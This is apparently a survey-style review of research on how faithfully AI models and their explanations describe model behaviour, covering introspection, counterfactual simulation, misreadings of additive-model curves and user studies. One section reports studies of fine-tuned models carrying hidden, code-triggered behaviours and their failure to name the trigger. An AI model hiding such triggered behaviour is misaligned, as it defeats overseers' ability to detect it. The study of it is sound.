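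Other results are less favorable. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and an instruction-following Llama-3.1-8B to predict how their own answers and each other's would change. Training improved the predictions substantially, but each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. It isn't clear why this result differs from Li and colleagues', since they used nearly the same models. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a different advantage. When training changed a model's behavior, its explanations followed the new behavior more closely than they followed the fixed examples it was learning from.

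*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports the most discouraging result for describing a whole function. In four families of models, training improved a model's predictions of its own response to a single prompt, but not its knowledge of how it tends to behave across situations. In the toy readmission model, this would be like learning to state any patient's risk but still being unable to say that age stops mattering after 80.

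### Describing what fine-tuning changed

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its training changed it. They produced 4,760 slightly modified versions of a model, each with a hidden favorite topic. One version mentions American basketball if the user's message begins with a code starting with 432, and otherwise answers normally. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these versions and tested it on the other 100 by asking "What topic were you trained on?"

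On a scale from 1 to 5, the adapter's answers scored 4.76 for the Qwen3-4B model, while answers to the same question without the adapter scored 1.21. Another language model's guesses about the topic, based on answers to 20 ordinary questions, scored 1.38 because the topic rarely came up without the code. Self-description is clearly useful in practice here, since an outside observer has little evidence.

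However, the adapter learned a narrow skill. On models fine-tuned on news stories, it scored 1.25 at identifying the headline behind the stories. A second adapter trained for that task scored 4.22 on headlines but only 1.22 on hidden topics.

The researchers also trained adapters to report the code that reveals the topic, but these failed on all 100 test cases for each of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that this task is harder because the model has to work backward from a mechanism that recognizes the code to the code itself. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in models that took risks only after a certain trigger. The models responded to the trigger almost perfectly but did badly when asked about it. Describing a function requires stating which inputs lead to which outputs, and so far these methods have recovered the outputs much better than the inputs that produce them.

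### Predicting a model from its explanations

Most users will ask an ordinary model why it gave an answer, rather than train one to explain itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactual simulation to test whether the model's explanation helps an observer predict its other answers. The tested model answers a question about one case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The observer, another language model, predicts the tested model's answer for a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it.

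The cases came from seven datasets. Three were medical (heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer), three concerned income, bank marketing and employees leaving their jobs, and the seventh consisted of moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. In the first six, the similar case was a real record that differed in at most two features. Using real records avoids impossible combinations, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. The researchers tested 18 models on 1,000 pairs of cases from each dataset and used five observers.

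They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

normalized gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

Here A_with and A_without are the observers' average accuracy with and without the explanation. For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%. This removed 9.6 of the 27.5 percentage points of error, a normalized gain of about 35%.

| Tested model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five observers wrong despite the explanation |
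|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 35% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% | 7.8% |

Every tested model's explanations helped observers, with normalized gains from 11% to 37%. Very small models did worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models weren't consistently better. In the Qwen 3 family, the explanations helped observers more than the models' full reasoning did, though the explanations averaged 135 words and the reasoning 722.

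The gain doesn't depend on whether the tested model's answers are correct. Qwen 3 32B was right only 55% of the time on the six datasets with known answers, but its explanations were still fairly informative about its answers, with a normalized gain of 36%.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it, which happened in about 5–15% of cases. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. The count also includes cases where the observers would have been wrong without the explanation, so not every case is as clear as this one.

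The normalized gain also varied widely between datasets. It was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas, where the explanations of Gemma 3 12B made predictions worse, with a gain of −30%. In tests with Qwen 3 32B, the gain shrank as the researchers allowed the two cases to differ in more features. An explanation of the answer to one case is mainly informative about the function near that case.

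### Would any explanation have helped?

The observer has the same general knowledge for both predictions, so this knowledge alone can't produce a gain. But an explanation could prompt the observer to use its knowledge better without revealing anything about the tested model.

Some of the gain probably comes from explanations making the observers less likely to predict a change. Without explanations, the observers expected too many changes. When the tested model gave the same answer to both questions, they wrongly predicted a change in 17–39% of cases, depending on the observer. With explanations, they did so in 12–20% of cases. Any text that makes a good case for the original answer might have a similar effect. It would be useful to compare the observers with a rule that always predicts the same answer.

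Explanations also helped better observers less. They raised the accuracy of Qwen 3 32B as an observer from 65.0% to 76.9%, but that of Gemini 3 Flash only from 79.4% to 84.2%. Gemini had less room to improve, but it also gained a smaller share of the possible improvement (23%, against 34% for Qwen). Today's models are stronger than either, so they may gain even less. The gain for people could be different, since language models' predictions often differ from people's.

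Mayne and colleagues tested the alternative by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The replacement model had no access to the tested model's computation.

| Family of tested models | Gain with own explanations | Gain with another model's explanations | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
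| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

The researchers emphasize that a model's own explanations were better in every family, and the differences are statistically reliable. But about nine-tenths of the gain remains when a different model writes the explanation, and self-explanations raise observers' accuracy by only about one percentage point more. Another capable model could therefore have supplied most of what these explanations convey by considering why anyone would give that answer.

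Occasionally, observers can predict a model's answer from its own explanation but not from another model's. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a certain employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation gave most weight to how recently the employee had joined, while Claude's listed a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. When asked about an employee who had more education and had been at the company longer, GPT-5.2 changed its answer. All five observers predicted this change when given GPT-5.2's explanation, but none did when given Claude's.

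The remaining advantage could come from the written reasoning that most of the tested models produce before answering, which the replacement models couldn't see. The Gemma models don't produce such reasoning, and they had the smallest advantage, at 1.7 points of normalized gain. Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence of introspection. However, a model may explain its own answers better because the same general habits, such as how much weight it usually gives to salary, shape both its answers and its explanations. It wouldn't need to consult the computation behind a particular answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a result that fits this more cautious reading. Models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their text is, than at predicting that of other models.

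## What can readers wrongly conclude from an accurate description?

Readers can draw false conclusions even from a description that matches a model exactly, because they often need information that the description leaves out, and they guess at it.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about explanations of a neural network's score for one credit card applicant. The participants generally understood what an explanation stated. When it didn't answer a question, they rarely noticed, and instead guessed how the explanation worked and derived an answer from the guess. For example, four of the nine thought that an attribution's sign and size showed how changing the feature would affect the score. One looked at three negative contributions and concluded that the features' "values were low and we need to increase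 them".

In the toy readmission model, a blood pressure of 95 adds 0.25 log-odds. Someone who reasoned like this participant would want to lower the reading, but lowering it would raise the predicted risk further. Nine interviews are too few to show how common such mistakes are, but readers who fill gaps in a similar way could make all the errors below.

### The same contribution, different changes in risk

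A contribution of +0.7 log-odds roughly doubles the odds for any patient. It raises a 2% risk to 3.9%, an increase of about 2 percentage points, and a 50% risk to 67%, an increase of 17 points. The description "raises the risk by the same amount for everyone" is therefore true only if risk is measured in log-odds. "Doubles the odds" is correct for both patients, but a reader who takes it to mean "doubles the risk" would expect the second patient's risk to be 100%.

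Even specialists sometimes describe a change in risk without giving the starting risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a paper on editing additive models by hand, reports that the predicted likelihood of dying from pneumonia rises by 4.89% between ages 86 and 87. No single figure can be right for every patient, because the change depends on the patient's starting risk. If 4.89% means percentage points, the rise requires an increase of 0.2 log-odds for a patient who starts at 50% risk, but 0.45 for one who starts at 10%.

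*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice and Bob, for whom one more unit of some feature increases each person's log-odds by 1.61. Alice's predicted risk rises from 10% to 36% and Bob's from 25% to 62.5%, so only Bob passes 50%, the model's threshold for high risk.

The participants in the next test were AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan. They saw the coefficients of a small model with two features, an input and the resulting output, and predicted how the output would change if one feature changed. Each logistic model had a linearized version, whose coefficients add directly to the probability. The 36 people in the analysis predicted the direction of the change correctly slightly more often with the linearized models. When they predicted the size of the change, their most common answer with the logistic models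 was "don't know", followed by wrong answers, while most of their answers with the linearized models were correct. The success rate for size was probably between 23 and 50 percentage points higher with the linearized models.

However, the researchers deliberately didn't tell participants what kind of model the coefficients came from, so participants had to work out the scale from a few practice examples. The study is good evidence that bare coefficients mislead even specialists, but a sentence that states the scale and the starting risk might mislead them much less.

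Dervovic and colleagues' remedy is to change the model. Their linearized version replaces the usual conversion to probabilities with a straight line:

probability = 0.5 + score / 5.2

If the result is below 0 or above 1, the model uses 0 or 1 instead. In the toy model, age would then raise the predicted risk by up to 23 percentage points at any blood pressure, unless the total reached 0 or 1. An 80-year-old with a reading of 120 would have a predicted risk of 31% instead of 27%.

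On credit and bankruptcy data, linearized models ranked cases almost as well as the originals. But linearizing turns every predicted risk below about 7% into 0% and every one above about 93% into 100%. On one set of loan data, this happened to about 80% of some models' predictions. A hospital couldn't use such a model to distinguish a 1% risk of death from a 6% risk.

### Equally good models with different descriptions

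Suppose the hospital also records how long ago each patient left school, and every patient in the training data left at 18. Age and time since school then carry the same information, so the toy model could split the effect of age between them in any proportion.

| Log-odds per year of age, from 50 to 80 | Log-odds per year since school, over the same period | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|
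| 0.04 | 0 | Only age matters |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | Both matter equally |
| 0.06 | −0.02 | A long time since school is protective |

All three models make the same prediction as each other for each training patient, just as x1 + x2 equals 2·x1 whenever x1 and x2 are equal. An exact description of any one of them would be faithful. They disagree only about unusual patients. For a 75-year-old who left school at 40 and has a blood pressure of 120, they predict 23%, 16% and 32%.

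The general name for this problem is concurvity. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) define perfect concurvity as the case where some curves, not all zero, add up to zero for every data point, after adding a constant if necessary. With two features, this means there are curves h1 and h2 such that h1(x1) = h2(x2) for every patient in the data. A developer can then add any multiple of h1 to one shape function and subtract the same multiple of h2 from the other without changing the prediction for any of these patients.

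Two features can be interchangeable in a model even if they are uncorrelated. For example, if x1 is distributed symmetrically around zero and x2 is its absolute value, their correlation is zero, but a V-shaped function of x1 can give the same outputs as a linear function of x2.

Features that nearly coincide cause a milder version of the problem, because a little noise can affect which one gets the credit. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that more data may help if the features coincide only in the sample. More data cannot separate them if one always determines the other.

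The training method may determine which description a reader gets. When Siems and colleagues gave a neural additive model two identical features, it used both. When they added a penalty for correlated contributions, it relied mainly on one, with no preference for which. The *Supplementary Material for Neural Additive Models* recommends nearly the opposite, switching off randomly chosen features during training so that the model spreads credit more widely. Two developers with the same data could publish "only x1 matters" and "x1 and x2 both matter", and each would describe their own model correctly.

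The penalty worked better when the features were merely similar: at a correlation of 0.9, the model was more likely to choose the feature that determined the outcome. But Zhang and colleagues warn that even a method that always returns the same model doesn't give full insight into the data. In one of their artificial datasets, the outcome depends directly on x1, x5 and x6, and x5 is almost exactly the square of x3. A model using x1, x5 and x6 had a typical error of 0.528. Replacing x5 with x3 raised the error only to 0.539, and random noise alone accounts for 0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing experts several equally good models instead of one.

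Models with interactions have even more freedom. Zhang and colleagues use the formula

min(x1, x2) − 0.1·x1 − 0.1·x2

where min means the smaller of the two values. "The single-feature term for x1 slopes downward" is an accurate description of the formula. But whenever x1 is the smaller value, raising it by 1 *raises* the output by 0.9, because most of its effect is in the interaction. Explainable boosting machines avoid this with a step called purification, which, as *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) explains, puts the whole of a feature's separate effect into its own curve.

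Attributions for a single prediction can also differ between methods. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Non-uniqueness isn't always a serious problem in practice. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) found that four ways of fitting additive models gave closely matching curves, even though some methods produce smooth curves and another produces steps. Fitting a model a second way is a useful check, but it isn't conclusive when features are strongly dependent, because two methods that both spread credit evenly could agree on an arbitrary split.

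### Reading the model as the world

The 1990s pneumonia models predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, and so did the additive model that Caruana and colleagues later trained on 9,847 patients. The additive model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, got earlier and more aggressive care. It is accurate to say that asthma lowers the predicted risk in this model, but a reader who concludes that asthma protects people from pneumonia has mistaken an effect of treatment for an effect of the disease.

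The model may still be right about the patients it was trained on. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, point out that it estimates how likely a patient is to survive with usual inpatient care. Doctors deciding whom to treat at home need to know how likely the patient is to survive without that care. The original researchers had stated their assumption that the two probabilities would be similar for low-risk patients, but they were not similar for asthmatics.

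There is good reason to doubt that editing the asthma term repairs the model. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* sets it so that asthmatics have average risk, but acknowledges that their true risk may be higher. Lasko and colleagues object that such edits leave the main problem in place. Every other curve in the edited model still describes patients who received hospital care.

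The intensive-care model of Agarwal and colleagues is similarly surprising, because having AIDS lowers its predicted risk of death. According to the supplement, doctors thought this was probably correct. AIDS is a relatively treatable reason for being in intensive care, so a patient admitted for it probably doesn't have one of the more dangerous conditions that bring people there. Readers will find this description absurd if they think it compares patients who have AIDS with healthy people rather than with other intensive-care patients.

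In the same model, predicted risk falls when bilirubin, which forms when red blood cells break down, rises above 50. The researchers believe that doctors start dialysis and other critical care at about that level. "Risk is lower above 50" describes the model correctly, but if the researchers are right, a patient whose level rises past 50 hasn't become healthier. They also stress that the curves can't be used to predict what would happen if a doctor lowered a patient's fever or blood pressure.

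### From a faithful description to a claim about the world

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that better models and better descriptions wouldn't prevent these mistakes. Faithfulness compares a description with the model, and reliability compares the model's predictions with actual outcomes. Neither comparison shows whether the model reaches its predictions in the same way that the world produces the outcomes, which a claim about causes or mechanisms requires.

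In one real case, neural networks detected a viral lung infection from chest X-rays partly by looking at the markers that distinguish left from right. The markers helped predict infection because the images of infected and uninfected people came from different sources. Explanations of the networks accurately described this use of the markers. But in images from other hospitals, the markers weren't linked to infection, and the networks performed only about half as well.

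Tests at new hospitals can't reveal that a model relies on a coincidence if the coincidence holds at every hospital. Suppose sick patients always lie differently for an X-ray than healthy ones. A model that uses position to identify sick patients would then pass every test. A sick patient lying like a healthy one would reveal the problem, but no such patient would turn up. Researchers would have to suspect the problem and create the case deliberately.

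The hardest case is a model that gives the right answer for every possible input. Two such models can still compute their answers differently, and at most one of those ways matches how the world works. Both can have perfectly faithful descriptions, so a scientist who had the matching model would believe something true about the world only by luck. The three models in the school example come close to this case. If everyone always left school at 18, no prediction could ever show which of them correctly represented why older patients return to hospital.

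One possible response is to build causal knowledge into the model so that it can only represent the right kind of mechanism. Oh and Jin accept that we might then learn about the world from a faithful description of the model. But the causal knowledge would have come from the model's designers, and the description would only restate it.

The argument is convincing against the view that faithfulness and accuracy are sufficient. But predictive success can still be evidence about causes. In the X-ray example, tests at new hospitals can rule out some explanations, and scientists can combine those results with what they already know.

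Oh and Jin also accept that a description can suggest a hypothesis, as long as researchers have outside theory or evidence to judge it by. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) likewise treats explanations based on correlations as hints, but nothing stronger. Such hints did better than chance in the stroke study by Liu and Yang, where 11% of the unexpected relationships held in later patients, twice the rate for random pairs of features. But a conventional regression scan produced a shorter list of candidates with a higher success rate.

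Descriptions are better at exposing faults. The argument about causes doesn't rule out this use, because a report of a fault is a claim about the model or its data. GPT-6 Astra found nearly every flaw that Liu and Yang had planted in 24 models, although a script written for the purpose did too. In the intensive-care model, risk dropped strangely where a measure of how well oxygen passes into the blood equals 332. The researchers found that most patients had no measurement and that someone had filled the gaps with the average, 332. Doctors often skip the test for patients who seem healthy, so the drop reflected the doctors' judgment.

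### Where the data run out

A model returns a number for any input, so an accurate description of its curve can cover ranges where the model had no training data. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, the risk curve is nearly flat for heart rates between 40 and 120. "Heart rates from 40 to 120 carry about the same risk" would describe the curve accurately, but the data contain no heart rates in that range. For 91% of patients, the heart rate is recorded as 0 because it was normal or nobody measured it. A reader might think that a description of the curve near 0 is about people whose hearts have stopped, when it is about those patients.

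The toy model's blood-pressure curve grows with the square of the distance from 120. Suppose the training data contain readings only from 80 to 200. For a 50-year-old with a reading of 250, the model predicts a risk of 99%. If the curve were the same up to 200 but flat above that, it would fit the data equally well, and the predicted risk would be 59%. An exact description of either curve would sound equally certain at 250.

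A combination of values can also be missing from the training data even if each value is common, as with the 75-year-old who left school at 40. Each of the three models still adds up its contributions, without any sign that the training data contained nobody like this patient.

The data can also go out of date. If a hospital stopped sending asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, more of them would probably die. The model would stay the same, so its description would still be faithful to it. Lasko and colleagues therefore count the same hospital at a later time as a new site.

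### Safer wording for the toy model

The table gives wording that would prevent each error, assuming the school records and the range of readings described above.

| Error | Wording that invites it | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | "Being 80 rather than 50 raises everyone's risk by 1.2." | "Being 80 rather than 50 adds 1.2 log-odds. This takes a predicted risk of 2% to 6%, and one of 50% to 77%." |
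| Non-uniqueness | "Age matters, but time since leaving school doesn't." | "This model uses age and ignores time since leaving school. The data can't separate the two, and a model that used both could predict equally well." |
| Model and world | "A blood pressure of 170 raises the risk of readmission." | "The model predicts a higher risk at 170 than at 120. It can't predict what would happen if treatment lowered a patient's blood pressure." |
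| Extrapolation | "The contribution grows with the square of the distance from 120." | "Between 80 and 200, the contribution grows with the square of the distance from 120. The model had no data outside this range." |

There is some evidence that stating an explanation's limits helps readers avoid wrong conclusions. In Xuan and colleagues' interviews, people often kept their mistaken interpretation even after seeing another explanation that contained the right answer. The researchers then built a chatbot that tells users when an explanation can't answer their question and why, and supplies one that can. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognize conclusions that an explanation didn't support. It mentions only the limit relevant to the question, because readers given a full list would have to work out which limits applied.

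## How do people rate verbal explanations?

Many studies of verbal explanations rely mainly on people's impressions, asking whether a text is clear, whether people prefer it to a chart, and whether they now understand or trust the model. These impressions matter because a description is useless if people won't read it. But people can also give a high rating to a description that has misled them, since those who misread an explanation often don't notice, as Xuan and colleagues found in their interviews.

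### A credit refusal as a table and as text

*Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning* (Forrest, Sripada and colleagues, 2018) reports an early comparison of explanations in a table and in text (NLG stands for natural language generation). A neural network had refused someone credit. LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around a single case, gave each of nine features a number for its influence on the decision. One group of participants saw these numbers in a table, and the other read a text that software had generated from them using templates.

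| Rating from 1 to 5 | Table (16 people) | Text (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the decision | 3.63 | 4.35 |
| Ease of reading | 3.13 | 3.96 |
| Trust in a decision explained this way | 4.06 | 4.35 |

Only the difference in understanding was statistically significant. A short test gave mixed results. People who read the text were worse at identifying the features in the applicant's favor (64% correct, against 90% with the table). The text didn't mention these features until its last sentence, which listed four of them together, with their values. But its readers were better at recognizing that the decision wasn't close, probably because the text gave the overall balance as 81% to 19%. People with the table had to add up nine numbers to work this out.

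The table was also an easy rival to beat, since it printed influences such as −0.4091315961509456 in full.

### Convincing stories

Language models let researchers replace templates with fluent stories. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 turn the largest SHAP values for a prediction into a story of at most eight sentences. The 66 lay readers they surveyed found such stories convincing in 93% of cases, and the 36 data scientists in 78%. Both groups also responded to four statements about the stories, with the data scientists answering once for themselves and once with a general audience in mind.

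| Share who agreed | Lay readers | Data scientists, for their own use | Data scientists, for a general audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stories are easy to interpret | 92% | 61% | 92% |
| They make me more confident that I understand | 80% | 39% | 92% |
| They help me understand faster | 88% | 44% | 89% |
| I would like to use them | 92% | 61% | 83% |

The data scientists, whom the researchers recruited from their own network, thought the stories were useful mainly for other people. They expected the stories to give lay readers more confidence than the lay readers reported. But the lay readers never saw the SHAP values or a plot, so they were comparing the stories with no explanation at all.

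Another 68 people saw both stories and SHAP plots. Between 72% and 85% preferred the stories, depending on what they were asked, and the stories also helped them answer comprehension questions. The lowest share, 72%, favored the stories as a quicker way to understand the prediction. People actually took about 11% longer to answer questions with a story than with a plot, though this difference wasn't statistically significant.

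A convincing story can also be wrong. In one published example, GPT-4 wrote that a loan applicant lived in "their own house", although the record listed "rent" under housing. It also called savings of less than 100 Deutschmarks "significant". Five of the data scientists complained that the stories made assumptions that weren't necessarily correct, and one described a story as "postulating beyond the facts". This was partly because GPT-4 was prompted to write a plausible story about why the model *could* have made its prediction.

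Another of the surveys suggests that how convincing people find an explanation may depend little on information about the model. An image classifier had made mistakes such as labeling a lighthouse as a missile. For each image, the researchers found a part that changed the label when they blurred it. For the lighthouse, this was a cloud. Then 82 people wrote their own explanations of six such mistakes and compared them with GPT-4's. When GPT-4 was told which part mattered, people found its explanation at least as convincing as their own 75% of the time. Without that information, the figure was still 67%. In that case, GPT-4 suggested that the lighthouse's long shape looked like a missile, which is plausible but leaves out the cloud.

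### Adding text to a chart

Text can supplement a chart rather than replace it. Heart specialists interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* liked SHAP charts for their quick overview, but several found the labels unclear. One said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." The labels became clear once someone briefly explained them.

In *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) tested two kinds of text added to a chart for a model that detects liver disease. ChatGPT wrote the first kind when asked only to explain the chart. For the second, it also received readable feature names, the meaning of each blood test and the model's purpose. Five laypeople and two doctors rated how understandable each version was, from 1 to 5.

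| Explanation | Laypeople | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart alone | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Chart with generic text | 2.64 | 3.9 |
| Chart with text that uses the context | 3.28 | 4.2 |

The laypeople's ratings more than doubled, but even the best version scored only slightly above the middle of the scale. The doctors could already read the charts and wanted shorter texts. Seven participants are far too few to estimate the size of either effect. In early trials, ChatGPT sometimes confused the average prediction with the prediction for the individual patient. The researchers added definitions to the prompt to prevent this, because a reader who needs the text to understand the chart is unlikely to catch such an error.

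### Seven charts with and without text

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) is the largest of these studies of added text. In it, 128 people recruited online each rated the same seven charts twice, once with a text written by GPT-5.6 Sol and once without. Half saw all the charts without text first, and the other half saw them all with text first. The charts came from published studies on topics such as credit risk, heart attacks, bicycle rentals and faulty circuit boards.

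Even without the text, participants received a description of the task, the source of the data and the name of the chart type. The text also explained how to read the chart, interpreted what it showed, and gave an example or analogy and a practical implication. After each chart, participants rated their understanding of how the model worked and their trust in its prediction from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Chart alone | Chart with text | Estimated gain | Participants whose average rose | Stayed the same | Fell |
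|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 | 55% | 19% | 26% |
| Trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 | 56% | 23% | 20% |

Both gains are statistically reliable but modest. The median participant's average rose by 0.14 on each rating, equal to one extra point on one of the seven charts. The mean gain is higher because some people gained much more.

People who rarely used tools for explaining AI gained the most on both ratings. This makes sense because they had the most to learn about reading such charts, but people who start with low ratings also have more room to move up. Frequent users of AI in general gained more trust than infrequent users. People with a master's degree or higher also gained more trust than everyone else (0.42 against 0.16), but their reported understanding didn't rise reliably more, so the extra trust is hard to attribute to better understanding. The researchers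 treat these comparisons as exploratory.

The text raised understanding for all seven charts, from 0.19 for a model that predicts people's jobs from their biographies to 0.53 for the circuit boards. But it isn't clear that people got these gains by reading the text. The circuit board text is about 200 words long, which takes roughly 50 seconds to read at normal speed. The median participant spent 14.8 seconds on that page, including the time to enter both ratings, and had spent slightly longer on the version without text. Many participants must have skimmed the text or skipped most of it. They may have picked out the part on how to read the colors, or felt better informed just because an explanation was there.

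In an earlier version of the study, with 63 people and texts by GPT-4o, participants spent about twice as long on the pages with text. The gains were slightly larger, at 0.43 for understanding and 0.30 for trust.

Seeing both versions may also have affected the ratings, because participants could have guessed what the researchers were comparing. To avoid this, Truss and colleagues also compared the two groups using only the version each saw first. The gain in understanding was the same, at 0.35, but the gain in trust shrank to 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to +0.32. This comparison is much less precise, so it doesn't rule out an effect on trust, but the evidence for that effect depends on people rating both versions.

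### Does understanding produce the trust?

Truss and colleagues used a mediation analysis to examine whether the text raised trust by raising understanding. The analysis splits the gain in trust into two parts:

total gain in trust = (gain in understanding × link between understanding and trust) + remainder

Reported understanding rose by 0.351 points and trust by 0.255. If one participant's understanding rose by a point more than another's, their trust tended to rise by 0.682 points more. Multiplying 0.351 by 0.682 gives 0.239, so all but 0.016 points of the gain in trust went along with higher reported understanding.

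This result fits the idea that people trusted the predictions more because they understood the models better. But the researchers varied only whether the text appeared, not how well people understood it. Each participant gave both ratings for the same chart, so anyone who simply liked the text might have rated both higher. Trust could also have come first, if people who found a prediction believable concluded that they understood the model.

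More importantly, the study didn't test understanding. Someone who read that "Every year of age after 20 adds 0.02 log-odds" in the toy readmission model might well report understanding the model better, even though the sentence is false. Truss and colleagues themselves say that a logical-sounding text may create an illusion of understanding.

More trust helps if people had trusted a good model too little, but it does harm if the model is bad. Each scenario had only one model, so the study can't show whether the text helps people distinguish good models from bad ones. The texts also had a favorable slant. GPT-5.6 Sol was prompted to end each one with how the chart helps real users and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. The circuit-board text, for example, included the claim that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Leaving out the three scenarios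 whose texts contained performance figures reduced the gain in trust only slightly, to 0.22, but the remaining texts were written from the same prompt.

Some studies measure trust without comparing verbal explanations with anything else. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read reports that a language model had written from SHAP values for heartbeats. Eleven agreed that the report "increases trust" in the prediction, but they might have said the same about the SHAP chart alone.

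### Text, plot or both?

These studies compare different things, so their results look more consistent than they are. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compares formats directly. Its participants rated explanations of Bayesian optimization, a method that recommends which settings to try next. The explanations were given as plots, rules or ordinary language, and all three formats scored between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5 for understanding the recommendation, compared with 3.4 for no explanation.

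| Comparison | Study | Raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text or table | Forrest and colleagues | 39 people | Higher reported understanding with text |
| Text or plot | Martens and colleagues | 68 people | 72–85% preferred text |
| Text or plot | *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* | 213 people, including a group with rules | No detectable difference |
| Both or plot alone | Dwiyanti and colleagues | 7 people | Higher ratings with both |
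| Both or plot alone | Truss and colleagues | 128 people | Higher ratings with both |

The second and third rows seem to conflict. One possible reason is that SHAP plots are unusually hard for beginners, who might welcome almost any text instead. The questions also differed, and asking people which of two formats they prefer can reveal a slight preference that separate ratings would miss.

Adding text to a plot raised ratings in both studies that tried it. Neither study compared the combination with text alone, so they don't show whether adding a plot to a good text would also help readers.

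### Language models as raters

*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) compares text alone with text and a plot, but its raters were language models. GPT-5.4 rated explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and usefulness for taking action. It did so in four roles: a machine learning developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user with no technical background. It rated text with a plot higher than text alone on all eight qualities.

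However, the text was mostly labeled lists of numbers or changes, such as "PaperlessBilling: No -> Yes", rather than sentences, so a plot may add much less to a well-written paragraph.

To check GPT-5.4's ratings against people's, the researchers had 48 participants rate explanations of two models' predictions about one telephone customer. They measured agreement on the four explanations that had no plot. Each was rated on eight qualities, which gave 32 average ratings, and the rank correlation between these and GPT-5.4's ratings was 0.69. Much of this correlation could come from agreement about the qualities instead of the explanations. If people and GPT-5.4 both give higher ratings for clarity than for usefulness, the correlation will be positive even if they disagree about which explanation is clearest.

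Agreement between people and GPT-5.4 varied widely by quality. They ranked the four explanations identically for simplicity, but the correlation was only 0.39 for clarity and −0.89 for usefulness in taking action, where the rankings were almost reversed. None of these figures is reliable, because there were only four explanations. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues conclude that language models can help screen explanations but can't replace human raters.

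Ratings also depend on which language model gives them. The rank correlation between GPT-5.4's and Claude Opus 4.7's ratings ranged from 0.39 to 0.80, depending on which quality they were rating. For overall understandability, GPT-5.4's ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with Claude's but only 0.18 with those of the smaller Mistral Small 4.

GPT-5.4 rated explanations 1.3 to 1.8 points lower for simplicity in the role of the end user than in the other roles. Real beginners may react the same way, but the check averaged over all four roles, so it doesn't show whether the language model can imitate beginners.

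### Ratings of whole curves

Very few of these ratings concern descriptions of a whole shape function. Forrest and colleagues and Martens and colleagues studied single predictions. Dwiyanti and colleagues added a chart of which features matter most overall, which doesn't show how the prediction changes as a feature rises. Truss and colleagues showed curves in only one of their seven scenarios, on bicycle rentals. These were partial dependence plots, which give a model's average prediction at each value of temperature, humidity or wind speed. The text raised reported understanding of these plots by between 0.19 and 0.41 points.

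GPT-5.4 also rated partial dependence curves in *XAI-Arena*. It rated them the least understandable of the five kinds of explanation when they were presented only as text, probably because the text listed values and readers had to work out the curve's shape themselves.

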